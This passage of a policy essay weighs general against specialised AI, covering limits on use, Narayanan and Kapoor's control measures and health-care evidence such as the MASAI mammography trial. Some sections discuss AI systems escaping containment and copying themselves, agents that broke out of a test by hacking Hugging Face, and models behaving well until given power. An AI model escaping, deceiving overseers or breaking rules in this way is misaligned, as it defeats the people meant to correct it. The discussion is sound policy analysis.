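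For a hospital choosing a product today, *F* may not matter. Google has already paid to train Gemma 3, so anyone adapting it only has to compare *a* with *S*. A general model can therefore displace a specialised one in a particular field even if the general model never earns back its cost. But anyone deciding whether to train the next general model still has to count *F*.

The sum also leaves out several costs that differ between fields. Some fields have data that the general model was not trained on, such as a mining company's private drilling records. If adapting the model to such a field cost $45 million, the saving would be only $5 million, and it would take 200 such fields to recover the $1 billion. Where adaptation costs more than building a specialised system from scratch, the general route is always more expensive. This may be common among systems that need little computation, such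 as AlphaFold.

Running costs also favour small systems. If the general model costs one cent more per use, and people use each product a billion times over its life, the saving in each field falls from $45 million to $35 million and the break-even point rises to 29 fields. At five billion uses the saving disappears. Barnett recognises this and expects developers to compress their models after fine-tuning where the task allows. Translation, for instance, may need much less computation than running a company. On his account, specialised products survive, but developers make them by shrinking general models instead of training new ones from scratch.

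An adapted general model may cost more to prove safe because it can produce so many different outputs. Testers can compare a mammogram reader's scores with known diagnoses, but an assistant that writes free text can give wrong doses, invent references or answer questions outside its purpose. If the extra testing cost $25 million per field, it would take 50 fields to recover the billion. Developers could share some tests of the underlying model among products, which would lower the extra cost per field. But the products would also share the model's faults, as Barnett points out. A hospital that checks one system's answers with another gets little protection if both are built on the same model and make the same mistakes.

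Given these costs, general models probably have the clearest advantage where there are many tasks, each relying on ordinary language and with too few users to pay for its own system. A heavily used product with a fixed task and unusual data is most likely to remain separate.

### Predicting and recommending

Companies that build general models have given a commercial reason for doing so. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Barnett's post, Anthropic wrote that its planned models could begin to automate large portions of the economy, and that it believed the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. There is a strong case that automation on that scale requires general systems, for the reason Bostrom gave. The case is weaker for particular benefits such as a new drug, which Drexler's separate services might provide.

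Some funders already act on the expectation that general systems will displace specialised ones. According to the Marginal Revolution blog post *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, the pattern in its title is one big reason why Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, quickly rejects a fairly large number of proposals. If many investors do the same, specialised systems will receive less money and improve more slowly, which will make the prediction look more accurate than it was.

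These arguments don't show that general systems are desirable, and some of the people most confident that they will win are horrified by the prospect. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The book itself warns that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Ngo also expects unified agents to overtake Drexler's services eventually, though he considers the services significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

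The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* bases a tentative recommendation on the prediction. It first considers restricting agents, since they are the dangerous part, and promoting language models that work only as tools. But because people seem likely to build agents anyway, it suggests that society might do better to speed up research on agents, so that dangerous ones arrive while the language models they could use are still weaker planners.

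The weak point is the claim that people will build agents anyway. Whether they do depends partly on what governments forbid, so a forecast that assumes governments will fail can't also show that they shouldn't try. Ngo is pessimistic on the grounds that global coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it. Someone who accepts this could still favour restrictions that delay general systems by a few years, if the delay would help researchers learn to control those systems.

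## The case for limiting the use and not the model

A ban on general AI would need many governments to cooperate, but a hospital can decide by itself what an AI system may do on its wards. For this reason, people who favour limiting use would restrict what each system may do in each setting, while accepting that general-purpose models exist and will keep improving. Their approach doesn't depend on whether general systems will displace specialised ones, because the same restrictions can apply to both.

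Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with a stake in several AI start-ups, says safety is a property of the application, not the technology. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* quotes his comparison with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An official who inspected only the motor would learn little about the danger.

### Ability and permission

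Workplaces already limit what people may do, even when they are able to do more. A nurse may know which drug a patient needs but have no authority to prescribe it, a limit that health professionals call scope of practice. An engineering firm may let a graduate calculate the loads on a bridge but require a senior engineer to sign the drawings. A site manager may check an operator's certificate before handing over an excavator, and forbid digging near a gas main without a permit.

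A hospital could treat an assistant built on a large language model similarly. It might let the assistant search guidelines and draft letters, but require a doctor to approve every prescription and not connect the assistant to the drug pumps. Most of the assistant's general abilities would then have no way to affect a patient.

Some regulators and commentators are considering similar approaches. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI with driving and practising medicine, and recommends evaluating it continuously in real use rather than certifying it once. Regulators can't foresee what a system will do with tools that don't exist yet. The US Food and Drug Administration has suggested a "competency assessment" for medical devices that use generative AI, which it describes as loosely inspired by how physicians train.

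I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, gives a medical reason for looking at use. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), he explains that the same system may perform very differently in two hospitals because their staffing, resources and training differ. He also points out that, although the FDA often says it does not regulate the practice of medicine, it is hard to say where approving an AI system ends and practising medicine begins.

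Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and edits the journal *NEJM AI*, thinks AI lacks common sense about the real world. In *One Med-AI Won’t Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026), he says it misses the cues in a patient's posture and body language. That is a reason to keep clinicians involved when a patient needs examining, but it doesn't settle which models to build.

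### AI as normal technology

The main theoretical statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

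They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from deployment. A better model changes little until somebody builds a product around it and an organisation learns to use that product. They accept Sutton's lesson about methods but don't think it extends to products. A social-media feed, for instance, runs on general learning algorithms but still needs something like a million lines of ordinary code.

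One of their examples is a program from the hospital-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on doctors' own diagnoses of the condition it was supposed to predict. Because the program did a single task, a rule allowing only narrow systems would have permitted it. Checks on its performance in hospitals exposed the fault.

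Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee into revealing a password might use AI to read public profiles, choose a target and write a friendly email. Each step could equally be part of a marketing campaign. Refusing all such requests would avoid helping the criminal but make the model useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters.

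Their account of control partly answers Gwern's objection to human approval. They agree that a person who must approve every action will either become a rubber stamp or lose business to a less careful competitor. But they list several controls that don't need constant approval:

- Least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires. An assistant that drafts discharge letters can read the relevant patient's record but cannot open the payroll.
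- A circuit breaker stops the system when some measurement passes a set limit. Financial markets adopted such curbs after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part.
- Reversible actions let a person undo a mistake, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file.
- Escalation passes uncertain or risky cases to a human and lets the system handle the rest.

These controls suit some work better than others. Physical work depends more on controls that act before the machine moves, because its mistakes can be harder to undo. A construction company can't undo a cut gas main the way a hospital can restore a deleted appointment.

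Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict AI by task, because risk can vary more within a field than between fields. An insurer might use AI to reject claims or merely to turn scanned forms into text, and a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat both the same.

### Cost, reversal and enforcement

Holders of this view prefer limits on use because they leave harmless uses alone. If a government blocks a model because criminals might use it for fraud, hospitals and engineers lose it as well. Ball (2025) and his co-author, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarise the claim that regulating use leaves developers free to experiment without needing licences or having to meet many technical standards. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that if the makers of general tools are liable for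 what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers and doesn't dictate how hammers are made. The firm invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if lawmakers accept this argument.

But controlling uses also costs money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that rules requiring risk assessments before use can burden firms throughout the economy. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $100,000 testing an assistant, the total would be $100 million, possibly far more than the cost of testing the underlying model once. But that single test would not show how the assistant performs with each hospital's staff and patients. Limits on use are probably cheapest where a few dangerous tasks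 need close attention and the rest need little.

Permissions are also easier to change than limits on building models. A hospital that sees an assistant making mistakes can withdraw its access the same day, and can widen it if the evidence improves. Howard warns in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that the effects of regulating model development may be impossible to undo, partly because such rules could concentrate power in very few hands. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in May 2026 in a newsletter named after their essay, fear that restrictions on the largest models would lead to restrictions on publishing models and on access to them, and perhaps to permanent government authority over research.

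Their own historical example weakens this fear somewhat. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and later government decisions rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later supported online banking and shopping. Publishing a model's parameters is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. So limiting publication may preserve a choice that would be lost under a policy that limits only use.

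Perhaps the most practical argument for limiting use is that such limits are easier to enforce. A hospital has premises, records and a licence that it can lose. Narayanan and Kapoor say the robotaxi company Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Model builders are harder to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, a material that is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the core techniques are widely known and rivals can match leading models within months. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that legal limits based on a model's size or computing power soon lose relevance as the technology changes.

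Limits on use are also hard to enforce. In a December 2025 lecture reported by Mount Sinai, Kohane said many doctors were already using tools such as OpenEvidence, an AI medical search engine, without oversight by their health systems. A hospital can't enforce rules on a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators have struggled with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. The threat of losing a licence also doesn't deter criminals, who don't have one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds a day. Police would have to pursue each case, and the developer whose model made the frauds possible might face no consequences.

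Kapoor and Narayanan prefer an alternative they call resilience, which also needs competent government. It includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find security weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that the US government is poor at coordinating this work, which may be why a ban looks tempting.

### Losing control of the model itself

Limits on use apply where an identifiable organisation uses a system, but the general model still exists. They don't directly address Aguirre's worry that a general, autonomous and highly capable system could work around the people who run it. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some risks come irreducibly from the model. Nobody can count all the model's possible uses, and the witness called regulating those uses one by one a "losing game of whac-a-mole" for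 the more extreme risks.

The number of users makes this worse. If each of *n* organisations has an independent probability *p* of failing to contain its system in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1,000 organisations each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. This might be tolerable for dosing errors, since on average one hospital a year would have a failure and the harm would stay there. But if a system could escape and copy itself, one failure might endanger everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that organisations deploying AI deal with the risks of their own uses and not with systemic risks, so some other body would have to deal with the risk of escape.

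Narayanan and Kapoor reply that control over access reduces this risk too. They divide the feared sequence into two steps: an AI system's capability brings it power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They would stop capable systems from gaining power, whereas many safety researchers concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. A system without passwords, money or control of machinery has fewer ways to do damage, and one that escapes still has to get past the defences of other organisations.

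They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before giving it anything important to run.

This reply is reasonable for a system that works under a competent operator and can't defeat the controls around it. It is much weaker for models still inside the companies that develop them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face broke out of a test, where no hospital's or engineering firm's rules applied to them. Sector rules can miss such systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) addresses a related problem. Ball and his co-author propose regulating the large developers themselves, which could cover this case.

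Permissions also fail when anyone can download a model and set its permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour publishing models because it spreads power and helps defenders, but they acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change their approach, but copies already published could not be retrieved.

Another weakness of gradual trust is that a system might behave well during low-stakes work and differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can catch it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI. They also admit that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Their confidence depends on a forecast that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them.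 In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects their optimism and considers it urgent to make technical progress on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in 2025 briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better measurements settled the question. A speculative risk in this sense can still be large. AI researchers may also have less time than the astronomers, who had years to take their measurements.

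In their 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their position is therefore closer to Aguirre's than one would expect from the slogan about regulating use. They still oppose most attempts to control AI at its source, including removing dangerous abilities from models.

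### Where the three views part

Five questions about evidence divide the specialised-only, displacement and limited-use views. The limited-use view can hold under almost any answers to the first four, but it fails if organisations can't enforce limits on use. The specialised-only view, by contrast, depends on favourable answers to most of the questions.

| Question | Specialised-only view | Displacement view | Limited-use view |
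| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have specialised systems delivered? | Yes, enough to make general systems unnecessary | Either answer; past success may not last | Either answer |
| Do general models beat them? | No, or by too little to justify the danger | Yes, in most fields and after counting costs | Either answer; a yes makes general models more worth keeping |
| Do narrow systems become general as they improve? | No, or developers can prevent it | Either answer; a yes would speed displacement | Either answer, if permissions keep up with new abilities |
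| Can developers cut a general model down? | Yes, if specialised products are to come from general models; otherwise developers must train them from scratch | No, or only with a serious loss of quality | Either answer; a yes would add a second safeguard |
| Can rules hold? | Yes, for rules on what developers may build | No, for rules against building general systems | Yes, for rules on what each system may do |

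## What specialised AI has achieved in health care

Health care is a good place to check what specialised AI has achieved, because hospitals can run randomised trials and regulators publish lists of the products they authorise. The best results so far come from programs that help doctors find disease in images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

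### Making a mammogram reader

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, is a neural network that scores mammograms for signs of breast cancer. Developers of a product like this first choose a finding for it to detect. The finding should be visible in the images, common enough to supply plenty of examples, and worth catching early.

Breast cancer screening also suits specialised AI, and screening programmes are short of staff. In Germany, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). They review hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) cites figures from 2011 to 2016 in which the German programme detected only about 70 per cent of cancers.

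The developer then collects scans and labels each one with the correct diagnosis. A biopsy can confirm a cancer. Confirming that a patient was healthy takes longer, because the developer has to check that no cancer appeared in the following years. Using the radiologist's original opinion would be quicker, but it would train the network to miss the same cancers the radiologist missed.

Transpara's developers used over 200,000 scans to train, validate and test it, according to The ASCO Post. Developers use training scans to adjust the network's parameters and validation scans to compare versions. They then use test scans, which play no part in either step, to measure how well the finished network does on new images. All the images of one woman have to go into the same group, because otherwise the network can score well by picking up features peculiar to her breasts.

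Somebody must also decide what happens at each score. Transpara rates an examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each level. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used the scores to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, give the rules:

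| Score | Rough share of examinations | What the hospital did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One radiologist read the images |
| 8 to 9 | 20% | One radiologist, with suspicious areas marked |
| 10 | 10% | Two radiologists, with suspicious areas marked |
| Above 9.8 | 1% (part of the 10% above) | As for 10, with instructions to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false |

A lower threshold catches more cancers but creates more work and false alarms. If the hospitals had also sent every case scored 9 to two readers, they would have roughly doubled the number of second readings.

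Developers usually test first on old scans, whose outcomes they already know. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran a system with the same ten-point scale on earlier mammograms from 429 women in southern Sweden who had been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Two radiologists reviewed the images to check whether the AI had located the cancer. At least one author was affiliated with ScreenPoint. Such a test can show that software would have pointed to a missed cancer, but not that a busy radiologist would have acted on it. Tests at other hospitals, with different machines and patients, are also needed to reveal out-of-distribution failures.

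Transpara has authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and carries the European CE mark. A hospital that buys it still has to fit it into the reading queue. In MASAI, radiologists could see the scores in their worklist from the start, but the marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the end of each reading, when the radiologist switched them on. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each examination without the AI results, and a high AI score sent the examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

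Monitoring begins once the software is in use. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then went through ordinary reading. Such a fault is easy to notice, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or two. The distribution of scores can give an earlier warning. If a new X-ray machine caused 15 per cent of examinations to score 10, instead of the usual 10 per cent, second readings would rise by half, and the hospital would know something had changed before it had any data on accuracy.

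### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Researchers then waited to count the interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are typically more aggressive, as the study's leader, Kristina Lång, explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Combined with the earlier report by Hernström and colleagues, they give these totals:

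| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recalls for further examination | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Such counts give four measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. The AI group had 338 + 82 = 420 women with cancer, and screening caught 338 of them, so the sensitivity was 80.5 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. The hospitals recalled 1,110 − 338 = 772 of the 52,623 women without cancer and cleared the other 51,851, so the specificity was 98.5 per cent.

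A recalled woman's chance of having cancer is given by the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It was 338 out of 1,110, or 30 per cent, so most recalled women did not have cancer even though the specificity was very high. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not have the disease, was 99.8 per cent. About one cleared woman in 630 had an interval cancer.

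In the group without AI, specificity was the same, sensitivity was 73.8 per cent and positive predictive value was 26 per cent. These figures describe radiologists working with or without the software, so they don't show how accurate Transpara would be on its own.

Screening detected 29 per cent more cancers per woman in the AI group and needed 44 per cent fewer readings. The reduction in readings came mostly from the trial's design, which sent about nine in ten examinations to one radiologist instead of two. The trial showed that the hospitals could drop those second readings without detecting fewer cancers. In a programme screening a million women, the same differences would mean roughly 1,400 more cancers found at screening and 920,000 fewer readings.

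The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. Lund University announced a 12 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial was meant to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and the result only just meets that standard.

The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, which leaves 65 extra cancers in the AI group to explain. Many may be slow-growing cancers that a later screening will find in the group without AI, in which case the women in the AI group gained earlier treatment. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those would be overdiagnosis. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

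Hernström and colleagues offer some evidence against overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. The rise in sensitivity can't show whether there was overdiagnosis, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Results from the same women's later screenings would help, and Lång calls for such studies and for research on costs in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

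MASAI did not measure whether fewer women died. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and its researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the hospitals used one manufacturer's X-ray machines.

Studies elsewhere have found similar gains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, cites two that did not assign women at random. In one, cancer detection rose by 17 per cent, while reading workload fell by 34 per cent and false positives by 32 per cent. In the other, detection rose by 18 per cent and the positive predictive value by 20 per cent. Differences between the groups of women may explain part of these gains, but they are close enough in size to MASAI's to make it less likely that the Swedish result was due to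 chance.

### Why a good test result may not travel

A program can perform worse at a new hospital even if its sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same. The positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

PPV = (*Se* × *P*) / (*Se* × *P* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *P*))

where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *P* is prevalence. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity of MASAI's AI group to its own prevalence and to two invented ones.

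| Who takes the test | Prevalence | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at a clinic for women with symptoms (invented) | 10% | 86% |
| MASAI's AI group | 0.8% | 30% |
| A population at lower risk (invented) | 0.2% | 10% |

A company that tested its product in the clinic could truthfully report that 86 per cent of alarms were correct, even though nine alarms in ten would be false when the same product was used to screen the low-risk population. In practice, sensitivity and specificity usually also change, because clinic patients tend to have larger and more obvious tumours.

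Epic's sepsis program, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of failure in deployment, missed two-thirds of cases, a sensitivity of about 33 per cent, and also raised many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and that the program has a specificity of 90 per cent (both figures are invented). It would catch about 17 of the 50 and raise 95 false alarms. Nurses would answer nearly seven alarms for every case caught, and might reasonably start to ignore them.

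MASAI is much less prone to the error in Epic's tests, where doctors' antibiotic prescriptions gave the program part of the answer. Its researchers took the correct diagnoses from pathology reports and the regional cancer registry, and the software had no access to either when it scored the images.

Good average performance can also hide particular kinds of failure. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers diagnosed after a clear screening with tomosynthesis, an X-ray method that builds a picture of the breast in layers. An AI system located 16 of them correctly. In 11 others it marked the wrong place, so a radiologist who trusted the mark would have investigated healthy tissue. Screening had already missed all 46 cancers, so the results don't measure the system's overall sensitivity. Radiologists who reviewed the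 images classified 19 of the 46 as true negatives, meaning that the earlier mammogram had shown no sign of cancer, and even better software may not find cancers like these.

### What FDA authorisation shows

By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76 per cent, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. From 1995 to 2014 it averaged fewer than two a year.

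The true total is probably higher, because the list is not comprehensive. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page explains that the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in its published summaries. The list also does not measure how many devices are narrow in ability. Mesko writes that none of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model, but the FDA was still exploring ways to mark devices that contain foundation models.

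The FDA cleared 1,553 of the 1,614 devices through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. This generally doesn't require a new clinical trial. Another 40 went through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The other 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

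Authorisation therefore shows that the FDA judged a device acceptable to sell for its declared purpose, but usually not that patients live longer or recover better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had evidence on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

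TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that companies led 32 of the 34 trials. It also reports that the researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that began after clearance. A device can be useful without a trial that counts deaths. For example, a hospital can check for itself whether a program measures a heart chamber as accurately as a technician in a tenth of the time. The lack of such a trial matters much more when a company claims that its product saves lives.

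### The costs of doing one thing

If each device looks for only one finding, a hospital that wants help with 20 findings could end up with 20 suppliers. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a software company's press release about a peer-reviewed study by its founder, reports that 502 of the 740 companies on the FDA's list had only one device there.

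False alarms add up too. Suppose that each of the 20 tools has a specificity of 98.5 per cent and that their errors are independent. The chance that a healthy patient gets at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.985<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of healthy patients would need a doctor to rule something out, even though each tool wrongly flags fewer than two in a hundred of them. Products that check a CT scan for many findings at once reduce the number of suppliers but don't remove this problem.

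A program that reports only the risk of breast cancer also can't identify other diseases, even if an image showing one raises its score. During MASAI, radiologists recalled five women who turned out to have lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Radiologists could also recall a woman because of symptoms she described, which are not in the image. MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every examination, whose general medical knowledge covered what the software lacked.

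Installation may not be a major obstacle. Lång calls it "a rather low bar" for mammography, since a hospital mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun installing it. But Swedish breast screening already had digital images, a central archive and an organised queue. The work is harder where records are on paper or in systems that can't exchange data, and hospitals have to repeat some of the work for every tool they buy.

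### Doctors' own skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths during the procedure. Numerous trials have shown that this helps doctors find more growths, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. A 2025 study examined how doctors who use the AI perform without it.

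Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

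Scientific American reports that the researchers suggest constant help makes doctors less motivated and less focused. That is plausible, but comparing records from before and after the centres had AI can't establish it. Doctors may have chosen to use AI for certain patients, so the patients who went without may have differed in ways other than age and sex. The drop was also larger at centres that began with higher detection rates. The researchers told The Hospitalist that this shows even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, so some of the decline might have happened without AI.

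If the effect is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose AI raises detection by 6 points when it is on and lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. A hospital would then find more adenomas overall only if it used AI in more than half of its colonoscopies. The hospital would also become more vulnerable to a software failure, because doctors would have to take over at short notice with weaker skills.

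Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the AI's marks only at the end of a reading, which might protect their skill because they had to search the image themselves first. The trial can't confirm this, because its main outcomes did not include how well radiologists read without AI afterwards. A general system could create the same dependence as a specialised one, so deskilling is a reason not to rely heavily on either. It still weakens Aguirre's picture of experts who stay in charge with better instruments, because the experts may become worse at catching the instruments' mistakes.

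### How far the benefits reach

Advocates of specialised AI claim that it can provide most of what people want from AI. Results from breast screening support this claim well. A system with a single task helped hospitals find more cancers with far less work, and the only general intelligence it needed was that of the radiologists.

That success covers a small part of medicine. By the end of 2025, pathology had nine entries on the FDA's list, microbiology had six, obstetrics and gynaecology had four, and psychiatry had none, according to GigHz. Each device is counted under the FDA panel that reviewed it, and the list leaves out software that doesn't count as a medical device, so these figures understate how much AI some specialties use. But they suggest that specialised products have spread mainly where the images and computer systems already existed.

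Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who founded GigHz, says better support could help with many decisions in internal medicine. The relevant facts about a patient may be spread across notes, laboratory results, medication lists and earlier visits rather than contained in one scan, and a developer can't easily reduce the decision to one score. Much of this work is reading and writing, and companies now offer doctors assistants for it that are built on large language models. Because these assistants rely on general models, they are at most narrow in use, and any benefit they bring would not support the case for a world without general models.

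## What specialised AI has achieved in engineering, exploration and construction

The achievements of specialised AI are harder to establish outside medicine, because companies rarely run anything like the MASAI trial. A car maker doesn't design the same car twice, once with AI and once without, and a mining company has little reason to report its failed drill holes. The best evidence comes from engineering, where researchers can compare an AI system's answers with those of established software. In prospecting and construction, most claims come from the companies that build or use the systems.

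### Designing with a surrogate model

Car designers use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to predict how air will flow around a new shape before anyone builds it. A program called a solver divides the space around the car into many small cells and calculates the flow through them. This is slow, so engineers increasingly add a surrogate model, a neural network trained to approximate the solver's results. *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (2025) puts the time for one prediction at seconds or milliseconds.

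A design team would build and use a surrogate roughly like this:

1. Choose what may vary, such as the slope of the rear window, and over what range.
2. Run the solver on a sample of designs spread across that range.
3. Train a network to predict the solver's results, such as the pressure on each part of the body, from the shape alone.
4. Test the network on solver runs that it did not train on.
5. Use it to score a large number of new designs, and keep the best.
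6. Run the solver on those finalists.

Suppose a team wants to compare 100,000 designs and the solver takes 10 hours for each. Testing them all would take a million solver hours. If the team instead runs the solver on 1,000 designs and uses the results to train a surrogate that needs one second per design, the solver runs take 10,000 hours and the 100,000 predictions take about 28. Checking 20 finalists with the solver adds 200 hours. The total is about 1% of the million hours, not counting the time to train the network. A team with only 50 designs could test them all in 500 solver hours, so it would gain nothing from a surrogate unless it already had one.

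The last step matters because a search tends to select designs that the surrogate overrates. If all 100,000 designs had the same drag, and the surrogate's errors were random and independent with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the design with the lowest predicted drag would look more than 4 per cent better than average. All of that advantage would be error. A surrogate that is accurate on average can therefore still be wrong about the design it ranks first.

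*Faster by Design* (2026), from IBM Research, describes a surrogate for race cars. Aerodynamics specialists at the racing-car maker Dallara produced and validated the simulations, which cover six operating conditions on straights and in corners. The researchers judged the surrogate accurate enough for early design, and gave an example in which it helped to optimise part of a car's shape. They don't claim it can replace the solver for final decisions.

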